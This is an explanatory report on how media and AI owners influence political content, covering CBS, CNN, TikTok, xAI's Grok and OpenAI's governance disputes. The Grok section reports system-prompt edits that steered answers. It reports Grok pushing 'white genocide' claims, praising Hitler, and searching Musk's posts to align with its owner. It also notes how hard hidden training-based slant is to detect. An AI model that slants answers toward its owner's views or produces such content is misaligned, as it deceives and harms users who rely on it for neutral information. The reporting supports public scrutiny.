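### Paramount, CBS News and the regulators' conditions

David Ellison's film company, Skydance, agreed in July 2024 to buy Paramount, which owned CBS. The sale needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcast stations. That October Trump sued CBS, accusing its programme *60 Minutes* of editing an interview with Kamala Harris to make her sound better. Many media lawyers thought the case was weak. In July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle, mostly for Trump's presidential library. Paramount's outgoing owners made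 that decision before the Ellisons took over.

The FCC approved the sale about three weeks later by a vote of two to one. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, denied that the lawsuit had affected the review. Skydance had promised the FCC in writing that it would offer a range of political viewpoints, appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS, and have no diversity programmes. Anna Gomez, who voted against the deal, objected that the FCC was taking unprecedented control over newsroom decisions. If the FCC had ordered CBS to change its coverage, a court would probably have found the order unconstitutional, but it is much harder to challenge a promise that a buyer has volunteered.

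Ellison chose Kenneth Weinstein, the former head of a conservative think tank, as ombudsman. In October 2025 he bought *The Free Press*, an opinion and news site critical of the mainstream media, for a reported $150 million. He made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News, although she had never run a television newsroom.

The most disputed decision at CBS came on December 21, when Weiss withdrew a *60 Minutes* report hours before broadcast. The report was about Venezuelan migrants whom the United States had sent to a prison in El Salvador, and CBS's lawyers and standards staff had cleared it. On December 8, Trump had complained that *60 Minutes* was no better under its new owners. The same day, Paramount had launched a hostile bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. The takeover would need approval from Trump's administration. The reporter, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues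 that the decision to withdraw the report was political. Weiss said that the story was not ready and needed an administration official on camera. It ran four weeks later with added written statements from the government but no on-camera interview with an official.

An editor could in good faith have asked for more reporting, and CBS did eventually broadcast the story. But the delay meant the administration could hold up a story by refusing an interview, and it looked very bad because the company wanted a favour from the administration at the time. No message from Ellison about the report has become public.

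The change at CBS may also reflect what the Ellisons believe. Larry Ellison is a long-standing Republican donor and, like Weiss, a strong supporter of Israel. David Ellison's politics are less clear, since he gave almost $1 million to help re-elect Joe Biden in 2024. The best-known evidence about CBS consists of appointments and individual stories like this one, which cannot show whether its coverage as a whole has changed.

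### Warner Bros. Discovery and CNN

Warner first agreed in December 2025 to sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix, which withdrew after Paramount raised its offer. ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026) puts the price of Paramount's purchase at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt. The purchase closed on 6 October 2026, and the combined company is called Skydance.

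Federal approval came fairly easily. The Justice Department cleared the deal in June (Manfredi, 2026, *Justice Department Clears Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger*). The main obstacle was a lawsuit that 12 states, led by California, filed in July, arguing that the merger would reduce competition. A federal judge temporarily halted the merger, finding that the states had raised "serious questions going to the merits" (quoted by Bode and Masnick on Techdirt). Paramount then agreed to wait until 2027 while the case ran (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Paramount agrees to delay Warner Bros Discovery merger until 2027*).

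The states settled in September instead, and Ellison agreed to produce 30 films a year. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, and opponents in Hollywood criticised the settlement, which the two sides defended as a "reasonable compromise" (Manfredi, 2026, *Paramount, State AGs Brush Off Warner Bros. Merger Settlement Concerns*).

CNN's future was the main political worry. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that David Ellison had assured Trump's officials he would make sweeping changes at the network, which Trump has attacked for a decade. But on the day the deal closed, when the CNN anchor Anderson Cooper asked him in front of staff whether he was pledging not to interfere in its news coverage, Ellison said, "Correct." According to *Paramount Skydance closes $111 billion Warner Bros. Discovery takeover* (2026), he has also promised an independent board to protect CNN from political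 interference, has kept its chief, Mark Thompson, and for now has kept the network separate from Weiss. He also backed CNN against the White House, which had barred its journalists until a judge temporarily restored their access.

These promises are very recent, but they have some value because staff and reporters can hold Ellison to them. The company has about $80 billion of net debt and must cut $6 billion in costs over three years, so it will probably lay off journalists whatever he thinks of their work. If it cancels a programme that annoys Trump, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the reason was politics or debt.

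### Who controls TikTok's algorithm

Larry Ellison gained a role in social media as well. TikTok's alerts had failed to stop Congress from requiring a sale, and in January 2026 a new joint venture took over the app's US business. Its most valuable asset is the recommendation algorithm, and control of it is divided:

- ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. It also keeps 19.9% of the venture, and its subsidiaries run TikTok's US advertising and online shopping.
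- The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data and sets the rules for posts.
- Oracle stores the data and supervises the algorithm. It owns 15% of the venture, as do Silver Lake, a private equity firm, and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi.

Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, which gives him an indirect stake of about 6% in TikTok's US business. He has far less control over it than Musk has over X. Oracle's access to the software matters more than its shares, but the other investors would have to accept any change Oracle wanted, or fail to notice it.

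The arrangement's legality is doubtful. Congress required the president to find that the sale had ended any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the algorithm. A licence from ByteDance looks very much like cooperation. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) makes that argument on behalf of a former ByteDance employee and two investors in TikTok's competitors, all of whom have a financial interest in the case. They also allege that Trump rejected an offer $6 billion higher and that the winning investors had all put money into his political projects or businesses.

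The government takes the opposite view. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that the venture operates independently of ByteDance and that federal employees may use the app at work. The office relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel for the facts. The opinion noted the retraining but did not discuss the licence.

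Before the sale, Oracle and Amazon also risked fines for their work with TikTok. The law penalises companies that host or distribute the app by up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The reporter Charlie Savage found that both firms were among those to which the Justice Department sent letters promising not to enforce the law. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, calls the legal theory behind the letters radical because it would let a president set aside an act of Congress. For a year, then, the companies of two media owners relied on the Trump administration's promise to protect them from these fines.

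### Whether TikTok's content changed

Within days of the takeover, users accused the new owners of hiding videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and Alex Pretti, a protester whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. Eight academics tested the claim in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* They compared the number of public posts containing words such as "ICE", the initials of the immigration agency, with the number about recipes and the Oscars. Political censorship would not have reduced posts about recipes, but posts on all these topics fell almost to zero on 25 January, when TikTok had a server outage, and began to recover a day later.

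The test could detect only large changes. If TikTok had hidden a few anti-Trump posts, or hidden many while promoting pro-Trump posts with the same keywords, the totals would have looked the same. TikTok says it has not changed the algorithm since the sale, but one of the researchers told NPR that outsiders cannot verify this (*Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, 2026).

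A later study, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), compared the two sides' visibility by tracking 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. Treating each of the 556,946 hourly readings as separate evidence made one side appear to be at a huge disadvantage, but hundreds of readings of one popular video provide little more evidence than a single reading. The gap disappeared when the study compared whole accounts, both for posts about Trump and for posts about Israel and the Palestinians. There were too few posts about immigration enforcement to judge.

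The study used a hand-picked sample of accounts and could have missed small effects. It also had no data from before the sale, so it could not measure what the new owners had changed. Even if it had found a tilt, that tilt might have predated the sale, since earlier research suggested that TikTok favoured Republican content in 2024, when ByteDance still ran it. So far there is no good evidence that the sale changed the feed's politics, and only weak evidence that it did not.

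### Which way the influence ran

There is little evidence that Bezos has changed the government's decisions, which he should sometimes have done if he were steering it. In April 2025 a news site reported that Amazon planned to show customers how much Trump's tariffs added to prices. The White House called the plan a hostile act, and Trump telephoned Bezos. Within hours Amazon said that it had considered the idea only for a small part of its site and would not go ahead. The tariffs stayed in place. Amazon also paid $40 million for a documentary about Melania Trump, far more than competitors had reportedly offered. Together with the withdrawn endorsement, these actions look like a businessman's attempts to protect himself from the government. The new line on the opinion pages fits that explanation less well, because it suits Bezos more than Trump.

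The Ellisons were pursuing acquisitions as well as protecting what they had. In January 2025, with Larry Ellison beside him at the White House, Trump said he would like Ellison to buy TikTok. A year later Trump announced that the app belonged to "Great American Patriots" and would be "an important Voice". Anupam Chander, a law professor, told NPR that the TikTok law had in effect let the president choose the owners. Trump's administration also approved both of David Ellison's big purchases. The Ellisons and the administration each had something the other wanted, so each could influence the other. But there is no proof that the Ellisons promised favourable coverage in exchange, and Paramount did outbid Netflix.

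Scholars call the extreme version of this "media capture". In Hungary, businessmen who had prospered under Viktor Orbán's government bought news outlets and in 2018 gave more than 400 of them to a single foundation friendly to the government. The United States is far from that, since its largest newspapers still investigate the president and state governments he does not control could hold up the Warner deal.

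Owners also have a choice in how they respond to pressure. Rupert Murdoch's family controls both the *Wall Street Journal* and television stations that need FCC licences. Yet when Trump sued the *Journal* in July 2025 over a story about a birthday letter to Epstein, the paper stood by its reporting and asked the court to dismiss the case. Bezos had faced much the same threats in 2018 and left his editors alone.

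Giving in has not protected media companies much either. In January 2026, with the Ellisons in charge of CBS, Trump's press secretary told its journalists that Trump would sue if they did not broadcast an interview with him in full. CBS said it had already planned to air the full interview. Disney, which owns ABC, paid $15 million towards Trump's library in December 2024 to settle a defamation suit. In April 2026 the FCC still began an unusual early review of the licences of eight ABC stations, and by October Disney was in federal court trying to stop the review.

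## How xAI changed Grok's political answers

Owners of newspapers and social media platforms influence politics mostly through what other people write. A company that runs a chatbot produces the political text itself, as Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan notes in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, complaining that rival chatbots were too "woke". Its chatbot, Grok, answers questions in its own app and replies to posts on X. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI, according to Timewell.

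Musk has been open about wanting Grok's politics to differ from its rivals'. A company spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20, a 2026 version, was "the only non-woke AI in existence". The company calls this truth-seeking and says it aims for neutrality. It is less clear how far Musk has also tried to make Grok repeat his own opinions, and how well this has worked.

### Four ways to change a chatbot's answers

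A company can shift a chatbot's political answers in at least four ways:

- Training data: a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet, and the company chooses what to include.
- Fine-tuning: the company trains the model further on examples of good answers, or on scores that hired workers give to its drafts. If the scores favour one political tone, the model learns that tone.
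- System prompt: these are standing instructions that the company gives the chatbot before any user writes to it. An engineer can change them in minutes, for every user at once.
- Sources: many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the company can block some sites or favour others.

Outsiders can see very little of this. Companies keep most of their training data and instructions to raters secret. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to print its system prompt, xAI has published many of Grok's prompts since May 2025, and Grok displays some of its searches. Beyond that, researchers can only compare answers, and they cannot tell from a slanted answer which of the four methods caused it or whether anyone intended it.

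### The February 2025 instruction

VentureBeat reported that in February 2025, about a week after xAI launched Grok 3, an X user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of the model's system prompt. The prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had not asked for approval. He said Musk had played no part and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Futurism then asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X. Its answer named Musk as someone often accused of it, and the instruction was gone. The line can have affected Grok 3 for only a few days because the model was so new.

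Babuschkin said the episode showed the value of letting users read the prompts, and he was right that it helped, since that was how they caught the change. But if his account is accurate, one employee could change Grok's answers for every user to protect Musk's reputation, without a colleague checking the change. Musk would not have needed to order it, because employees can guess what an owner would like, as this one may have done.

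### "White genocide" in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that there is an organised campaign to kill white South Africans. It did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims on X.

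xAI said two days later that the change was unauthorised and had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", IT-Online reported. It did not name the person responsible, who had got round its process for reviewing code. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok had also questioned how many Jews the Nazis murdered, as The Decoder (2025) reported, and xAI later blamed the same change.

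The change was easy to spot because it was clumsy. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have mistaken the replies for Grok's usual view. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that until then, Grok had often contradicted Musk, for example on immigration and transgender people.

### July 2025

In early July, after Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI changed the prompt and published the new instructions. This time it did not blame a rogue employee for the change. xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Fortune reported on 8 July that one answer after the change called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

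The same day, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, dropped the line about politically incorrect claims and apologised on 12 July. It said a change to the code around the model had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. xAI said it had removed the old code. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being too eager to please users. There is no evidence that he wanted the posts, which embarrassed the company just before a major launch. The episode shows that a company can push a model in a political direction and get much more extreme results than it intended.

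xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison paid for an account to check. In *Grok* (Willison, 2025), he describes asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Other users saw the same behaviour on abortion and immigration, although no official instruction told Grok to follow Musk's views, according to The Decoder.

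On 15 July xAI said, in a statement Willison reproduced, that when a user asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. It also identified xAI as its maker, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to "align itself with the company". xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological steering, reprints a version of the prompt instructing Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values".

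If xAI's explanation is correct, nobody had told Grok to look up Musk's opinions, so users could not have learned from a published prompt that it would do so. They found out because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had picked up Musk's opinions during training could give the same answers without searching.

xAI's openness also had limits. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, found that it refused to reveal its system prompt, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, relates.

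### How far the prompts moved Grok's answers

The *New York Times* measured the effect of the 2025 prompts. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, the interface for software developers. They repeated the questions with the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This method shows what the prompts did but would miss a political shift that came from training.

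By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

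Musk sometimes intervened over a single answer. When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk promised to fix it by morning. The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his main preoccupations, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). This is the clearest known case of Musk changing a specific political answer, because he publicly announced it and the new answer matched his own view.

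Musk could not fully control Grok's political answers, though. On 4 November 2025, election day in Virginia, the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended voting for every Democrat on a sample ballot from the state. A few screenshots are weak evidence of how Grok usually answered, but an owner with firm control of its politics would probably not have allowed that recommendation.

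### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokepedia". In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that the first version copied heavily from Wikipedia, sometimes word for word. Its articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had more citations, but Grokipedia had dropped many of Wikipedia's restrictions on unreliable sources.

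Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared 1,394 pairs of articles about government ministers from many countries. Four language models, including Grok, rated how neutral each article was, and no human raters checked the results. Overall, the models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and harsher on those from parties that supported gay rights, whom Wikipedia treated more favourably. The models differed in strictness. Anthropic's Claude rated only 25% of all articles as neutral, while the Chinese model DeepSeek rated 87% as neutral. But all four found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, though the gap was smallest for Grok.

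In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a different method on Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories, estimated how likely it was that each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a strict abortion law, but Grokipedia's sentence also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's.

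For about nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's biography seemed to have a more conservative author than Wikipedia's. For Democrats this was true only about half the time. The researchers then compared the difference with how each member of Congress had voted, on a scale that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative):

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × the politician's position

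Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia places politicians further apart on the political spectrum instead of favouring a party, perhaps because the model describes each politician as a supporter would. But by their formula, a Republican at +0.5 moves right by 0.18, while a Democrat at −0.5 moves left by only 0.05. Anyone to the right of about −0.3, including many moderate Democrats, gets a more conservative-sounding biography than on Wikipedia. The classifier also can't distinguish holding an opinion from describing one, so some of the difference may arise because Grokipedia's biographies include more about politicians' beliefs.

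The study also tested whether Grokipedia favoured candidates Musk had backed financially. In races where his super PAC, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000, the biographies of 27 Republicans shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in other contested races. The difference could easily be chance. The groups are too small to rule out modest favouritism, but there is no sign of a large effect.

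Grokipedia, an encyclopedia owned by Musk, has some influence on what his competitors' chatbots tell people. An analysis published in March 2026 found about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Grokipedia itself had about 6.7 million visits in June 2026, according to an estimate cited in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

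Readers can suggest corrections, and Grok used to decide on them within minutes. DiResta and Robertson found that the decisions stopped around 24 April 2026, and that by August more than 13,000 suggestions were waiting. A rewrite in March had also caused the public log to list some accepted corrections as rejected, even though their text was in the articles. xAI had announced neither change, and outsiders could not tell whether it was preparing a new version or had lost interest.

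### How Grok compares with other chatbots

Other companies' chatbots have political slants too. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked several models more than two dozen policy questions, requesting answers of at most 30 words, and a reporter recorded which side's arguments each answer gave. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides' arguments in 57%, according to The Decoder. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

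OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that a 30-word limit leaves little room for context. The *Post* tested the models through the API, with a short system prompt adapted from an earlier academic study, so the results describe the underlying models better than the products most people use. The results suggest that xAI had not trained the left-leaning tendency out of Grok at the time of the test. The Decoder says this is probably because Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their answers. The right-wing site Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

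Tests of other kinds place Grok further to the right. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not distinguishable from zero. For Sweden's 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' positions on 107 proposals, and Grok's differed most from the rest. Grok scored +1.55 on letting the state deport dual citizens, on a scale up to +2, while the others averaged +0.68. Its answers were mildly against introducing a third legal gender, while the others' were in favour.

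On 21 October 2026, just before the American midterms, the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor (林, 2026, *AI也有政黨傾向？*). It asked about each race three times, let the models search the web, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. When the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 91.7% of the time. Each model refused more than 300 of its 1,437 requests.

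These percentages exaggerate how partisan the models are, because a model that only slightly prefers one party may still pick it every time when forced to choose. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. The test used the API, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43.

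In a test by the company Vetto, Grok looked the most neutral. Another model played the user in 54 scenarios, each a conversation of 26 to 30 messages, and a panel of four models judged whether the answers stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini scored lowest of these four, although it was the most balanced model in the *Post*'s test. Answering a short question even-handedly is a different skill from resisting a persistent user, so no single figure for a chatbot's "bias" can measure both.

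Grok still stands out for how much it has changed. Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok's answers had shifted noticeably with politics in Washington. There is also much more evidence that Grok's owner intended its changes. In the *Post*'s test, OpenAI's model was more one-sided than Grok, but OpenAI is not known to have instructed it to favour the left, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible. A slant that a company leaves in place can still mislead users, even if nobody intended it.

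None of these tests measured whether the chatbots' answers changed anyone's vote. Few Americans use AI directly to understand politics, though nearly half sometimes use it for news, according to a March 2026 survey that Schaul cites. When Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

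### Changes that would be harder to find

Users found the worst changes of 2025 within hours or days because they could read Grok's prompt, watch its searches or see that a reply was absurd. A subtle change in training would leave none of these clues. If a company rewarded slightly warmer descriptions of one party during fine-tuning, each answer might be defensible on its own, and only someone who had asked the same questions many times before and after the change would notice.

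*Don't Change My View* proposes a statistical test that looks for shifts in a model's answers on a topic without access to the model's inner workings. It works best with a baseline from before the change, which doesn't exist if the model was slanted from the start. A new version also usually differs from the old one in so many ways that a political shift could be accidental. Even a clear result would not show who wanted the shift.

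Published prompts do not settle the matter either. Convovo added no system prompt of its own, yet every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. The hidden text may only have explained how to use the search tool, which would be ordinary, but nobody outside the company could check.

Other evidence counts against precise hidden control. Musk publicly complained about Grok's answers for much of 2025, which he would hardly have needed to do if he could quietly correct them. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok relied heavily on the *New York Times*, one of the outlets Musk most distrusts, for the 2026 Senate races. Yet Grok recommended Democrats on a sample ballot in November 2025 and chose mostly Republicans in Convovo's test less than a year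 later. Different questions, newer models, different search results or deliberate retraining could explain the contrast.

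## OpenAI and Anthropic: control of the company and election money

Six years before he founded xAI, Musk demanded control of OpenAI, which he had helped to start. The other founders refused, he left, and in 2024 he sued them. The lawsuit made public emails and private notes that the founders wrote while bargaining with one another. AI lab leaders rarely say in public how much power they want or whom they would trust with it, so these documents are unusually good evidence of both.

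### The fear of an AI dictator

Sam Altman and Musk worried that the wrong people would control advanced AI, and their first remedy was a committee that included both of them. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a foundation that would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other founders of technology companies. Both emails are in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation from the court case. Musk answered "Agree on all", according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

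OpenAI began that December as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Musk gave it about $38 million by 2020, which a judge listed as an undisputed fact in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. By 2017 the founders believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks, would cost billions of dollars to build, more than donors would give. Musk, Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, therefore discussed a for-profit company.

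Musk wanted more than half of the shares and the job of chief executive. He set out his plan for the board in an email of 13 September 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published. He would appoint four directors, and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would therefore "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, which would reduce his share of the votes to a quarter.

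Musk's plan would have required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one, so any two directors on a board of seven could have blocked an appointment. Musk's four directors could have used this rule to preserve his majority for as long as he liked. The other founders could also have used it to keep out his allies, and he may have meant it only as a safeguard against bad appointments.

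A week later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that control, but he had also said he had to be chief executive, a job he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, so they thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

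They also had doubts about Altman, who wanted to be chief executive too and whose reasons, they wrote, kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" They did not say which goals they meant. Altman had reportedly considered running for governor of California that year, and in July he had published a political platform to recruit candidates for state elections, so they may have been asking about an ordinary career in politics. They also credited Altman with resisting Musk over control, an issue they had neglected partly because they were thinking about their own shares.

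Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could either leave and start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages "childish at times" and wanted ten days away to think.

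According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it before. He also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and in a discussion of who would succeed him, he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published this account during a lawsuit against him, and he might describe the conversations differently. But his email shows that he asked for control at the start, and Zilis's messages from the time show that he insisted on a majority of the shares.

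Brockman's private notes also show a less noble motive for the refusal. He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, then wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". Still, Brockman and Sutskever believed Musk gave OpenAI its best chance of success, and they risked losing him and his money by objecting. People who cared only about getting rich, or only about building AGI first, would have had good reason to sign.

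In early 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI become part of Tesla. The others did not want that either, and he left the board in February. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, and moved its staff and nearly all of its intellectual property into it.

### The dismissal and return of Altman

To guard against one-person control, OpenAI left the nonprofit's board in charge of the subsidiary. Between 2019 and 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion without gaining a vote on that board. Altman, by then chief executive, held no shares.

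On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever, one of the four, told him on a video call. Brockman, who had been chairman, resigned the same day and described the call in a post that Fortune (2023) quotes.

The directors did not say publicly what Altman had been less than candid about. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that he and Sutskever had disagreed over how fast to sell AI products and how to limit the harm they might do. Helen Toner, another of the four, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI's next board hired to review the episode concluded in March 2024 that the directors had removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. It also found that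 his conduct had not required his removal.

Altman's dismissal lasted less than five days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats.

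Court documents have since revealed some of the bargaining. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports that Altman pleaded several times to attend board meetings, that the directors refused, and that OpenAI's representatives met Anthropic to discuss a merger. Altman also exchanged messages with Nadella and Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman, about how to replace the board. PC Gamer calls this plotting, but it could equally be called negotiation, since the company was close to collapse and somebody had to propose new directors.

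Zuckerberg can keep his job at Meta because he has most of the votes. Altman had none, but he got his job back because OpenAI was worth little without its staff and its main investor was ready to hire them. Besides being loyal to Altman, the employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Leaving together would have let them keep much of the value that his dismissal put at risk. The directors had also given them almost no reasons for the dismissal. If the board had published its evidence on the first day, it might have kept more of the staff on its side, so the episode does not show that every attempt to remove a popular chief executive would fail.

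### Musk's lawsuit

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business that made them rich, and accused Microsoft of helping. He asked for Altman's removal from the board and $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity.

Much of Musk's case came from notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, after he and Altman had told Musk they were content to continue as a nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a for-profit company, and that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed course three months later, "then it was a lie".

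OpenAI published longer extracts and argued that Brockman was explaining to himself why they could not accept Musk's terms, and they never accepted them. The fuller text partly supports this. Just after the line about a lie, Brockman drafted a more candid statement that they had concerns and wanted to see how much they could raise. But he also predicted that Musk would correctly say they had not been honest with him. In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sent the main claims to trial. At that stage she had to read the evidence as favourably to Musk as possible, so her ruling did not mean she believed him.

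The three-week trial in Oakland, California, ended on 18 May 2026. After deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors considered a three-year time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The judge had already warned that this would be difficult, because the deadline for suing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

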